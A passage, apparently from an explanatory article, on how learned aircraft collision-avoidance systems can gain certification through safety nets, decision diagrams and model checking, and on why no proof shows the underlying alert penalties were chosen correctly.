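Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional approval processes up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of software criticality. A function whose failure could cause a collision would normally need more evidence than level C requires.

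A safety net makes that evidence easier to provide. In its guidance, EASA asks for a limit on how much worse a model might perform on new inputs than on its training data, which is hard to calculate for a large network. Christensen and colleagues argue that this gap is zero for a safety net, because they have checked every point on the grid and the grid contains every input the system can use. A decision diagram contains nothing learned, so a manufacturer could probably seek approval for it as ordinary software.

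### What no proof checks

None of these methods can show that the penalties used to calculate the table were right. If engineers raised the 2011 penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 and recalculated the table, an advisory would have to cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 10 percentage points, instead of one, to be worth issuing.

A new decision diagram would match that table exactly, and a new safety net would correct every error in its network. Model checking would correctly calculate the higher probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A comparison with the safe regions would probably find more states where the system withheld a safe advisory, but it would not measure how much the extra alerts would disturb pilots. People would still have to decide whether fewer alerts were worth the additional near misses.
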